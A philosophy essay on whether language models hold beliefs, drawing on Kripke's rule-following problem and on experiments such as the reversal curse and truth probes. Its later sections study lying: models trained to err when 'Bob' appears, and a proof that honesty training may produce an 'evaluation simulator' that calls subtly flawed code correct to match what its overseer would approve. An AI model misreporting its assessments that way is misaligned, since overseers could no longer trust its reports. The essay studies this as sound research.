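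Schwitzgebel has a partial answer, though he developed it for another purpose. He points out that the dispositional profiles of different beliefs can overlap. Believing that there are eight planets and believing that the number of planets is one less than nine involve many of the same dispositions, such as looking for the missing planet on a chart that shows seven. Schwitzgebel says that a person who fits one profile can therefore nearly fit the other "for free". The same is true of the beliefs that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese and that manganese is two places to the left of cobalt. This overlap explains why the two beliefs in each pair go together.

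Overlap cannot explain Fodor and Pylyshyn's original case, though. The profile for believing that John loves the girl has little in common with the profile for believing that the girl loves John, and a matchmaker, for example, would act differently on each. Overlap also doesn't explain why a person who can hope for rain can doubt that it will come, since hopeful people and doubtful people behave differently. And it doesn't explain why a particular person has the whole of any one profile.

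The more basic reply is that a theory of what belief is need not explain how anything manages to have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's comparison with extraversion suggests this, and in *dispositionalism vs representationalism* he allows that a stored representation might produce the pattern of dispositions in human believers.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this division of labour. They hold that, for anything science studies, we should accept whatever account of its nature the best explanation requires. If representations explain why all the important generalisations about belief are true, then representations belong to the nature of belief, and a dispositionalist who leaves the explaining to them has given up the dispositional account of what belief is. They treat personality traits as a case where nobody has yet found such an explanation. Knowing that Barack Obama is conscientious helps us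 predict that he will not leave dirty dishes in the sink, but his conscientiousness is not part of the mechanism that produces his behaviour.

Their principle is reasonable where one underlying structure explains every instance of a kind. Its implications are less clear when two sorts of thing show the same pattern for different reasons. Even if we discovered that sentence-like representations explain systematic inference in people, we could not conclude that a network without them lacks beliefs unless we had already agreed that the human explanation determines what the word "belief" applies to. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply, as they said in 1988, that no other explanation was available. That makes the question partly empirical, because a network that inferred systematically without sentence-like representations would provide another explanation.

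The complaint that dispositionalism does not explain systematicity is correct, but it does not show that belief is something other than a pattern of dispositions. The missing explanation does matter when we test a network, because no one can check a whole dispositional profile. We ask a colleague a question or two about France and assume that the rest of the profile is in place, because we know from long experience that these dispositions occur together in people. A representationalist could justify the same assumption for a network by finding the right structure inside it. A dispositionalist who has not looked inside has to sample the network's inferences directly, and several experiments show how badly the assumption can fail.

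### Facts that a model learns in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) invented facts about imaginary people, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on these facts. They worded each fact in many ways, but some facts always gave the name before the description and others always gave the description first.

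When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest version of the model gave the exact answer for 50% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first ones. When the question reversed the order, it got almost none right, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on facts about real people, without special training for the experiment. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

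These models could think the reversed thought, insofar as they could think anything. They could produce and process sentences in either order, and when "A is B" appeared in the prompt, they easily inferred that B is A. They failed to draw the inference when they had learned "A is B" in training. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds never have this sort of gap in inference, and they expected networks to have it.

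Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, found that models generally did better on reversals and simple syllogisms when the relevant information was in their prompt than when they had learned it through further training. Further training worked better when the researchers first had a model write out inferences from the training text and added them to it. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It was better than GPT-4o at giving the line of a poem that comes before a given line. Models' difficulty with reversals thus seems to come largely from the order in which ordinary language models process text, and less from anything that all networks share.

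The training text states widely repeated facts, such as the capital of France, many times in both orders, so a model that can answer both ways may have learned each answer separately. A judge who wants to test inference should choose facts that people nearly always state in one order. Cobalt's position relative to manganese also works well, because few people have any reason to state it in either order.

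### Putting two facts together without writing

A model that can answer two questions separately may fail to combine the answers. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2022) asked models questions such as who won a certain golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born, and also asked about each step separately. Even when models in the GPT-3 family answered both steps correctly, they got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models answered more of the separate questions correctly, but the proportion of these combined questions they got wrong hardly fell. The models did better when they could write out the steps.

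Success on such questions is hard to interpret, because a document in the training text may have stated the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed this possibility by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew from ordinary training. No training text could have contained the answers in these cases, so the models must have connected the facts internally. Their ability to do so depends on where a fact comes from, though this has no bearing on what logically follows from it.

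Whether such failures should count against a model depends on their cause. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that when a person cannot follow a long sentence but succeeds with more time or with pencil and paper, as often happens, this suggests a shortage of memory or attention rather than of knowledge. They make the same allowance for inferences with long premises. A language model that must answer without writing out intermediate steps is in a similar position. Millière and Buckner point out that a model cannot solve some problems with many successive steps in a single pass through its layers, and that writing out the steps lets it solve more of them.

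This excuse is weaker for two steps than for twenty, because a model only has to look up iron and then cobalt, and larger networks have plenty of layers for that. Even when written reasoning restores the right answer, the judge should check whether the model used that reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. In one line of research, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning. If a model writes "manganese is 25, so the element is 27, which is cobalt", the judge can change 25 to 26 and let the model continue from there. A model that uses its own steps should then arrive at nickel.

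### Whether a changed fact changes its consequences

Another way to test whether a model connects facts is to change one and see whether related facts change too. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, collected 5,000 edits to facts, with questions about facts that each edit should change and facts that it should not. If someone edits a model so that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. Editing methods that altered a model's weights often changed the target fact but not the facts that follow from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

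This agrees with the reversal experiments, in which models reasoned well from a fact in the prompt and poorly from the same fact in the weights. It also agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that surgical edits spread a false fact less widely than training on synthetic documents did. But those documents also discussed the fact's consequences, so the wider spread may partly reflect what the models had read. To credit a model with the inference, a judge would need to test it on consequences that none of the documents mentioned.

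In the running example, suppose an editor changes a model's weights so that it gives Lyon as the capital of France. If the model also says that ambassadors to France are posted to Lyon, the edit has produced something like the profile of a false belief, but if it still says Paris, the edit has changed only one answer. Another useful check is whether the model still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, since a change of capital would not affect the tower's location.

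### Training a network to recombine

These failures concern remembered facts, but researchers have also tested whether networks can learn to combine words by rule, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Ordinary language models are trained on so much text that nobody can be sure a test sentence is new to them, so researchers train networks on small artificial languages and withhold certain combinations. Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of success on these tests. In lexical generalisation, a network uses a familiar word in a familiar structure where that word never appeared in training, such as using a noun as an object when it had appeared only as a subject. Standard transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do this almost perfectly. In structural generalisation, a network has to build a grammatical structure that was absent from training,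 such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cat on the mat in the hall". Transformers failed almost completely at this in early tests, partly because of quirks in how the tests encoded meaning, and they improved considerably once other researchers removed those quirks.

In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and a transformer on made-up instructions in which nonsense words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" an instruction to repeat three times, so "dax fep" calls for three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then carried out 10 new instructions, getting about 81% exactly right. Lake and Baroni trained the transformer on a long series of such miniature languages, each with its own meanings, so that it had to learn how to pick up a new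 one from a few examples. It got about 82% right and tended to make the same sorts of mistakes as the people did.

Critics doubt that the network acquired real rules. Millière and Buckner report that it failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned and could not handle more repetitions than its training had included. Someone who understands "repeat three times" can generally manage "repeat nine times", so a network that cannot has learned something narrower than repetition. Its defenders can answer that the people in the experiment were not perfectly systematic either, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn compared networks with an idealised human.

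The comparison with people also matters when a model reasons better about familiar things than unfamiliar ones. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Lampinen and colleagues (2024) in which language models showed the same bias. They also describe work suggesting that a model can have a general procedure for syllogisms that its knowledge of the world sometimes overrides. This would be odd if the model only matched patterns, but anyone who has taught logic will recognize it from their students. A judge should therefore not require a model to reason equally well about every subject, since no person does.

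This work has not settled the dilemma Fodor and Pylyshyn posed in 1988. Researchers have found networks that trace a variable through a chain of assignments using the same method whichever variable it is, so networks can learn the general kind of operation that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought inference requires. Whether those networks therefore contain a language of thought, as the two would have predicted, is still in dispute, but a dispositionalist does not need an answer yet.

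### A model that answers in one direction

Suppose a judge asks an imaginary model about cobalt and gets these results, with 100 trials each and invented numbers.

| Task | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Name the element two places to the right of manganese | 97 |
| Name the element two places to the left of cobalt, in one word | 8 |
| Say whether a given element is two places to the left of cobalt (half the time it is) | 54 |
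| Name the element two places to the left of cobalt, after writing out the reasoning | 93 |
| Name the element two places to the left of cobalt, with the fact about manganese in the prompt | 99 |
| Point out the mistake in a chart that has iron two places to the left of cobalt | 21 |

The model can invert the relation when the fact is in its prompt, and it can reach the right answer by reasoning in writing. Without either aid, it doesn't produce the reversed fact and is barely better than chance at recognising it.

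On the dispositional account, this model is an in-between case. It has the most obvious disposition in the profile but lacks several that anyone would expect to come with it. Schwitzgebel lists "apparent failure to reason correctly", along with distraction and ignorance of related matters, among the conditions that only partly excuse a departure from the profile. The model gave 93 correct answers after written reasoning and only 8 without it, so it can draw the conclusion but has no tendency to do so unaided. Whether to say that it believes* the proposition depends on who is asking. "Yes" won't mislead anyone running a quiz that only counts rightwards, but "no" is more useful to a chemist who wants the model to check charts.

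A representationalist has to choose between two explanations of these figures. One is that the model has stored that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese, but the word "cobalt" is a poor cue for retrieving it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a stored representation can be available under few conditions or many, so on this explanation the model fully believes the proposition. The other is that the model has only a link from "two places to the right of manganese" to "cobalt", like the link from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat", which Millière and Buckner use to illustrate a transition that depends on particular words and follows no general rule. In that case the model believes nothing about cobalt's position, despite its 97 correct answers.

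Further questions could change which explanation is more likely. If the model reverses invented facts in the prompt equally well whatever names they contain, then it has a general way of inverting a relation, and the problem is in what the weights supply. If it reverses only well-known pairs, even the 99 becomes suspect. But neither result would let the representationalist determine whether the weights hold a proposition that is hard to reach or a one-way link.

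The dispositionalist should be able to say why the model's failure is worse than similar failures in people. Many people who can recite the alphabet hesitate over which letter comes before "r", but nobody concludes that they have no belief about it. They recognise the answer when somebody offers it, and they would notice a dictionary that put "r" before "q". The imaginary model scored 54 on the first kind of test and 21 on the second.

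## Telling a false belief from a mistake or a lie

Suppose a model tells a chemistry student that nickel is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, when the element there is cobalt. The model may believe this. It may have made the answer up, and would name copper if asked again tomorrow. Or it may have the right answer and be agreeing with a student who has already written "nickel". The model has a false belief only in the first case. Anyone who attributes beliefs on the basis of dispositions has to tell these cases apart, and some critics think this can't be done, because they doubt that dispositions can be false at all.

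### How a disposition could be false

Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but a crystal that fails to dissolve has not made a mistake. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear in what sense any disposition could be true or false, whereas a representation can misrepresent the world. They concede that dispositionalists can define beliefs as things that are true or false and add a further theory to explain why, but they say representationalists need no such addition.

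The dispositionalist can reply that truth and falsity belong to the proposition that names the profile, so nothing inside the model has to be false in its own right. A bet on a horse is only an arrangement about who pays whom, yet it becomes a losing bet when the horse loses. Similarly, a model with the profile for believing that Lyon is the capital of France is mistaken because Lyon is not the capital.

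This reply works only if someone can explain why the profile goes with that proposition. Schwitzgebel's comparison with personality doesn't help, because traits like extraversion don't have propositions as their content. A perverse judge could say that the model that names nickel has the true belief that nickel is three places to the right of manganese, but uses the word "two" to mean three. The model's answer would then be correct, so the judge needs a reason to prefer the ordinary reading before calling it an error.

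### Kripke's problem about addition

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this difficulty into a famous argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out step by step. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic says that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

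x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic asks which fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

Her disposition to answer 125 is an obvious candidate for what makes it true that she means addition. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so her dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that she means addition and gets these sums wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function and has calculated it correctly. Kripke's most general objection is that meaning addition determines how she should answer,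 and her dispositions determine only how she will.

The argument is about words, but it also applies to attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* explains that a desire, like a rule, sorts cases into those that fit it and those that don't. For example, a desire to smoke one brand of cigar is satisfied only by that brand. If nothing about a person determines which rule she follows, nothing may determine what she wants or believes either.

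Some networks behave much like Kripke's imaginary adder. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report that some models add almost perfectly up to the length of the numbers in their training data but fail abruptly on longer ones. They examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse. They think a model that had learned the rule would get worse gradually as the numbers grew, because extra digits strain memory but do not change the rule.

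If dispositions alone fix what such a network's plus sign means, then the sign stands for a function that agrees with addition for numbers up to a certain length, and none of the network's long answers is wrong. No one who used the network as a calculator would accept that. The abrupt collapse in accuracy is good evidence that the network has no general method of adding. But it does not bear on Kripke's own question, because a network that added correctly at every length anyone tried would still fit a function that differs from addition for longer numbers.

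### Whether ideal conditions can identify the errors

The natural reply to Kripke is that errors are what people say when conditions are bad. Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), describes a man who applies the word "horse" to horses but also to horsey-looking cows on dark nights. A crude dispositional theory implies that his word means "horse or cow". A better one would count only what he is disposed to say in good conditions.

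Kripke thought nobody could know what people would say in ideal conditions, because someone whose brain had grown enough to add enormous numbers might go mad. Boghossian answers that we accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything that would be true of an ideal gas. But he adds that only some idealisations are legitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would if it were much bigger and faster. Nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate.

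The restriction is useful for judging a network. A judge can have the model set out a long sum in columns, or set the program to always choose the most probable token. If the same weights then give the right total, the judge can excuse the earlier failure, as we would excuse a person who ran out of paper. If the model adds long numbers correctly only after further training, it has new weights, and its answers should not be credited to the old network.

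Boghossian has a more serious objection, that the theory is circular. What people believe on seeing something depends on what else they believe. His example is Neil, who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, and takes it for a magpie. Neil may think that magpies look like that, or that magpies are the only birds around, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. To describe conditions in which Neil never makes the mistake, the theorist must exclude every background belief that could lead to it, and there is no limit to how many there are. The theorist can only pick out these beliefs by their contents, but the theory was supposed to explain content in other terms.

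Some philosophers have resisted this conclusion. Alan Weir, in a later exchange with Miller, sketches a behaviouristic programme for recovering the difference between how people apply a word and how they ought to. If Boghossian is right, though, his argument also damages representationalism, because he directs it at leading theories of how a mental symbol gets its content, including Dretske's. An inner sentence can be false only if something makes it mean what it does. If its meaning comes from a disposition to use it in certain conditions, the same circularity arises, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's simple explanation of falsehood depends on a theory of meaning that we still lack.

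The circle is not a problem for Schwitzgebel because he never tried to explain content in other terms. He can say that Neil will recognise magpies in good light if Neil has no strange beliefs about birds. He also holds that the profiles describe how people ought to think as well as how they usually do. This gives him an answer to Kripke's complaint about "should", though it doesn't explain where the standard comes from.

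When we judge a network, we cannot take its other beliefs for granted, so we have to fall back on the joint definition of Ramsey and Lewis. This definition makes the perverse reading of the nickel answer much harder to sustain, because a model that used "two" to mean three would also have to give unusual answers when counting hands or halving four. But a sufficiently elaborate reinterpretation of every word could still make all the model's answers true.

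### What the surroundings contribute

Looking outside the model helps to exclude such rereadings. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical compound, which Schwitzgebel calls twater. Wayne lives on Earth, and his molecule-for-molecule duplicate, Dwayne, lives on Twin Earth. Most people find it natural to say that Wayne has beliefs about water and Dwayne has beliefs about twater, though both use the word "water" and nothing in their heads differs.

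This seems to refute dispositionalism, because duplicates should share their dispositions. Schwitzgebel replies that some dispositions involve a person's past or community. Only Wayne is disposed to treat the stuff in his glass as the same kind of stuff he drank as a child, because only he grew up with water. How much this difference matters depends on our purpose in attributing beliefs. If the two men were water engineers and somebody secretly swapped them, their colleagues would have no reason to worry, because the men would have exactly the same opinions on water treatment.

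A network has a history too. The texts that shaped its use of "nickel" came from people who applied the word to element 28, and the users who question it speak the same language. Its sentence is therefore about nickel and is false. The plus sign in its training text meant addition, so a wrong total for two long numbers is an error, whatever function the network computes. Kripke answered his own puzzle in a similar way, holding that we may say someone means addition if her answers agree with the community's in enough cases.

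Barman and colleagues argue that ongoing correction holds a human speaker to a rule, while a model taking a test is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. The difference seems smaller outside the test, where users complain and developers retrain the model. Boghossian raises a more basic worry about communities. A cow that fools one person on a dark night could fool 17,000 others, and if agreement decided what was correct, their shared mistake would not be a mistake. The judge should therefore use the community to learn what the model's words mean, and then check the periodic table to see whether the model is right.

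Surroundings do not always settle what a belief is about. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents from an imaginary world in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The models used this law to solve ordinary physics problems, which counts against saying that they had a true belief about a fictional place. A model's history determines what its words could be about, and its dispositions help to choose among those possibilities.

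### London and Londres

Even when it is clear what someone's words refer to, it may be unclear what the person believes. Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears wonderful things about "Londres" and accepts that it is pretty. He later moves to a run-down part of London, learns English from his neighbours without a dictionary, and concludes that "London" is ugly. He never finds out that both names refer to the same city. A person can believe something of a thing under one name and not under another, which philosophers call the opacity of belief.

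Pierre sincerely says in English that London is ugly, and denies it in French. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain opacity in general by saying that a person can have two representations of one thing without knowing that they stand for the same thing. On this account, Pierre has a separate representation for each name. They think dispositionalists can report that people behave differently in such cases but cannot explain why. Schwitzgebel classes Pierre as an in-between believer, who departs from the dispositional profile for the belief because he lacks a related piece of knowledge.

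The representational explanation is fuller because it includes what in Pierre keeps the two opinions apart. But much of the explanation doesn't depend on representations. Pierre learned the names on separate occasions, and nobody told him they were connected. Adding that he has two representations is informative only if there is some way to find them besides noticing that he behaves as if he had two. Psychologists can look for such a way in people, and researchers can look for one in networks.

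A language model can be compared with Pierre by checking whether its answers agree across languages. Moore and colleagues reworded and translated questions about values, and found models more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. But such inconsistency does not put a model in Pierre's position. Once someone tells Pierre that Londres is London, he has to give up one of his opinions. A judge can find out whether the model already has that information by asking it to translate the name. If it translates the name correctly and still calls the city pretty in French and ugly in English, ignorance that the two names refer to the same city cannot be the reason.

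The model may instead have learned the opinions from separate bodies of text that it fails to combine, just as it may fail to reverse a fact that it learned in one direction. Or it may be giving each audience the opinion that audience usually expresses, which is closer to insincerity. If the question were about cobalt, the judge could have the model fill in a table of elements from instructions in each language, a task in which neither audience would favor a particular answer. If the answers still differed, the most accurate verdict would be that the model matches the profile in English and departs from it in French. Neither "believes" nor "does not believe" would be true without naming the language.

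### Three profiles behind one wrong answer

Speakers who say "nickel is two places to the right of manganese" can have quite different dispositions. The table shows what a judge would expect in clear cases.

| Test | False belief | Fabrication | Insincere answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new conversations | Nickel nearly every time | Nickel, then copper, then iron | Nickel while the reason for pretending is present |
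| Set a task that needs the fact but doesn't ask for it | Gives nickel 27 protons, or "corrects" a sound chart | No consistent effect | Relies on cobalt |
| Offer a bet that wins or loses points | Backs nickel | Shows no steady preference | Backs cobalt if the points matter to its task |
| Remove the suspected reason for pretending | Still nickel | Still unsettled | Cobalt returns |

A fabrication is easy to mistake for a belief within a single conversation. Once the model has written "nickel", the word is part of its input, and later sentences will tend to agree with it. The model may explain nickel's chemistry and defend its answer. The judge should therefore start again in a new conversation.

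Repetition can also mislead. If the program always takes the most probable token, a model will make up the same answer every time, even if that answer was barely more probable than five others. To count as a belief, the answer has to stay the same across different wordings and influence the model's other answers. In people, low confidence changes the whole dispositional profile. Schwitzgebel notes that someone with little confidence in P hesitates to assert it, may keep quiet if a false statement carries a penalty, and is less surprised to be wrong. A model that fabricates an answer asserts it as firmly as any other, but lacks the other dispositions that go with belief.

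Showing that an answer is insincere takes the most evidence, because the judge has to find that the model fits the profile for believing that the element is cobalt, apart from what it tells this user, and also find something that explains the exception. Stingy Joe meets both conditions, since he plans his evening around the beer he denies having and has a motive for denying it. The mother, however, sincerely insists on some days that her son does not smoke marijuana and admits her worry on others, and Schwitzgebel thinks that neither "she believes he smokes" nor "she believes he doesn't" is accurate. If a model names nickel to users and cobalt in its charts, and the judge can find no instruction, reward or wish to agree that would explain the difference, the model is more like the mother than like Joe, and the evidence does not justify calling it a liar.

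### When internal signals disagree with the answer

For a more direct method, researchers often use truth probes. They give a model many statements already known to be true or false, record its activations for each, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart. They then apply the classifier to new statements. If the model says "nickel" while the probe marks the statement as false, one might conclude that the model knows its answer is false.

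In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2024) produced such disagreements on purpose by training models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes usually still recovered the correct answer, though less well on questions harder than those used to fit them. The researchers had installed the errors themselves and could check every answer. Someone who suspects a model of lying about something nobody has checked has neither a known source of error nor a verified answer to compare against.

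There are also doubts about what probes measure. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that two leading methods failed to generalise even in basic ways, such as to statements containing "not". A classifier that picks out true sentences until they are negated has found some regularity that went along with truth in its examples. Later probes may do better, but any of them could still be tracking how often people assert a statement, or how typical it sounds, instead of whether the model takes it to be true.

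Slocum and colleagues also used probes on the models in which they had implanted false facts. The probes often classified facts implanted by training on synthetic documents as genuine knowledge, but could still distinguish the blatantly false ones. The models also tended to abandon the blatant falsehoods when challenged, and this agreement gives some reason to trust both kinds of test. When the tests disagree, a dispositionalist will ask what else the internal signal predicts. If the model also bets on cobalt and draws up charts with cobalt in the right place, the signal belongs to a dispositional profile and the spoken answer is the exception. If the signal is unrelated to anything the model does, it shows only that the information is present in the activations. Whether that information is the content of a belief depends on standards that need separate treatment.

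### The limits of training a model to be honest

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by rewarding honest answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this cannot be guaranteed by feedback on behaviour alone. Their argument depends on separating truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. They represent an agent's beliefs as a model of its surroundings that assigns probabilities to the possible answers. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if

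Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every alternative ŷ, with the probabilities taken from the agent's own model. An honest agent can therefore say something false. The definition does not identify fabrications, though. If a model gives nickel a probability of 0.22 and four other elements slightly less, a flat statement that the element is nickel counts as honest, although the model hardly believes it.

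The main proof concerns questions whose answers the developers cannot always check. In one example, a model is trained to say whether a piece of code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. If every mark in training is right, two agents would earn full marks: one that reports its own view of the code, and one that predicts what the engineer will think, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. After training, they differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the honest agent reports the flaw and the simulator calls the code correct. A training method that favours capable agents but has no other bias may produce either. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible is a simulator.

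The problem is similar in structure to Kripke's, since a finite record of marks fits honesty and simulation equally well, just as a finite record of sums fits both plus and quus. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent has beliefs, so in their case there is a fact about whether it reports them.

The result is also narrower than its title suggests. It shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training methods probably favour one of the two agents, though nobody knows which. The proof covers questions about the values of variables that both the developers and the agent recognise, and it does not cover training methods that use evidence from inside the network.

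The proof also leaves open the possibility that a judge could detect a simulator afterwards. The simulator is disposed to call the flawed code correct when someone is marking its answer, but it may treat that code differently in other situations. Asked to choose a program to run on data it needs later, it might avoid the flawed one, and the judge would then have found an assertion that the model does not act on. How well this test works depends on the variety of tasks available. If the same engineer also marked the choice of program in training, the simulator would have learned to choose whatever the engineer would approve, and its choices would match its answers.

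## Finding out whether a specific stored content causes the answer

People explain what others do by naming particular beliefs, and they expect such explanations to be right or wrong. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the example of Alice, who wants to send some email and talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. Everyday psychology allows that she went there only because she wanted to see her assistant, even though her wish to send email would have been enough on its own.

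The same goes for inference. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and we assume that there is usually a fact about which beliefs he used.

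We can also ask which stored content caused a model to answer "cobalt". It may have gone from manganese to iron to cobalt, added two to manganese's atomic number, or learned the whole answer from a sentence in its training text. Schwitzgebel used Cynthia's trip to the fridge to argue that often no fact determines which of many closely related beliefs caused an act. Representationalists think such facts exist and that a theory of belief has to allow for them.

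### The causal objection

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dispositionalism cannot do this. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Beliefs cause behaviour and other beliefs, so a theory of belief should explain how.
2. A disposition causes nothing until an event, such as the activation of a representation, triggers it.
3. The dispositionalist may answer that the disposition's categorical basis does the causing. That basis is either neural or psychological.
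4. If it is neural, it varies too much. No brain area or type of brain state corresponds to a given belief, so the basis would be an enormous list of alternatives with nothing in common, and such a list supports no laws.
5. If it is psychological, the available candidates are mental representations. The dispositionalist has then accepted the rival theory, and the dispute begins to look verbal.
6. If the dispositionalist says instead that beliefs cause nothing, they cannot serve as premises in inference, which Schwitzgebel says they do.

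Schwitzgebel wrote in a 2002 footnote that he was unsure what to say about this, but he was willing to identify believing something with being in a certain categorical state, provided that the state and the dispositional profile occur together in every world that shares our laws of nature. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that brains vary too much for neural states to meet this condition.

The variety of bases matters when we generalise about every model that believes that Paris is the capital of France, but not when we study a single network, since anyone who has the file can inspect all its weights. We can make useful generalisations about fragile things even though china cups and houses of cards have little in common inside. But the generalisations about belief are much richer, and it would be surprising if so many of them were true of systems that shared nothing relevant inside.

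The weakest step is the claim that a psychological basis would have to be a mental representation. We may be able to describe a system's organisation more generally than by listing its weights, without attributing inner sentences to it. One candidate is an old proposal about how speakers understand a language.

### What card sorting adds

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum illustrate the effect of a specific content with the card-sorting experiment. The instruction to pile up cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts made people slower than the instruction to pile up clubs and spades. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that such effects extend beyond negation, since people also apply concepts joined by "and" faster and more accurately than concepts joined by "or".

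The dispositionalist can point out that the two instructions produce different profiles even before anyone times the sorting. For instance, people given the negative instruction would use the word "not" to explain the task. This does not explain why they are slower, but the slowness probably has to do with keeping the instruction in mind while they handle the cards. A dispositionalist can accept that such a thought has a structure that affects behaviour. The experiment tests people on an instruction they have just received, so it is weaker evidence about a standing belief, such as one about Paris held since childhood.

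### Explaining without naming a mechanism

The dispositionalist can also question the demand for a mechanism. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is a good answer to someone who suspects that the blow was unusually hard, although it leaves out the structure of glass. Critics of such explanations often cite a medicine that makes people sleepy because it is "soporific", which only means that it makes people sleepy. Even that answer rules out the possibility that the patient was simply tired, but it doesn't help a chemist who wants to know how the medicine works.

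Philosophers disagree about whether dispositions themselves cause anything. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that every disposition has a causal basis distinct from it and is itself causally impotent. If the structure of the glass and the blow are together enough to break it, fragility seems to add no further cause. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, replies that this depends on what causal relevance is. Candidates include explanatory power, lawfulness and counterfactual dependence (the effect would not have happened without the cause). She concludes that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts.

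Frank Jackson, one of the three who called dispositions impotent, and Philip Pettit later developed a compromise. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they consider a sealed flask that cracks because the water in it is boiling. One particular molecule, or a few, struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. The boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would do this, but did not itself strike the glass. Jackson and Pettit say that the higher-level property "programs" for the effect, because its presence ensures that some lower-level property produces it. We learn from this kind of explanation, but not from the account of the molecule, that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed.

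Beliefs could be causally relevant in the same way. If a model has the dispositional profile of believing that Paris is the capital of France, some pattern of weights and activations or other will lead it to send a traveller to Paris. Explaining that "it booked Paris because it believes that Paris is the capital" then implies that the booking would have been the same with a different wording or a different random choice of tokens.

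Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, also holds that ascribing a disposition can give a causal explanation without identifying an inner state as the cause. He thinks this makes dispositionalism safer than its rivals, because a theory that explains behaviour by the inner workings of the mind could turn out to be wrong about them. He compares such a theory to guessing at the parts of an unfamiliar car from how it responds to the pedals, when the car may have a completely different sort of engine.

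His example of how the guess could fail comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who pointed out in 1983 that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one set of belief-like states behind what it says and another behind what it does. Something like this happens in people after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. One such patient saw a snowy scene with the half that cannot speak and a chicken claw with the half that can. His left hand, which the silent half controls, chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that shovels are for cleaning out chicken coops.

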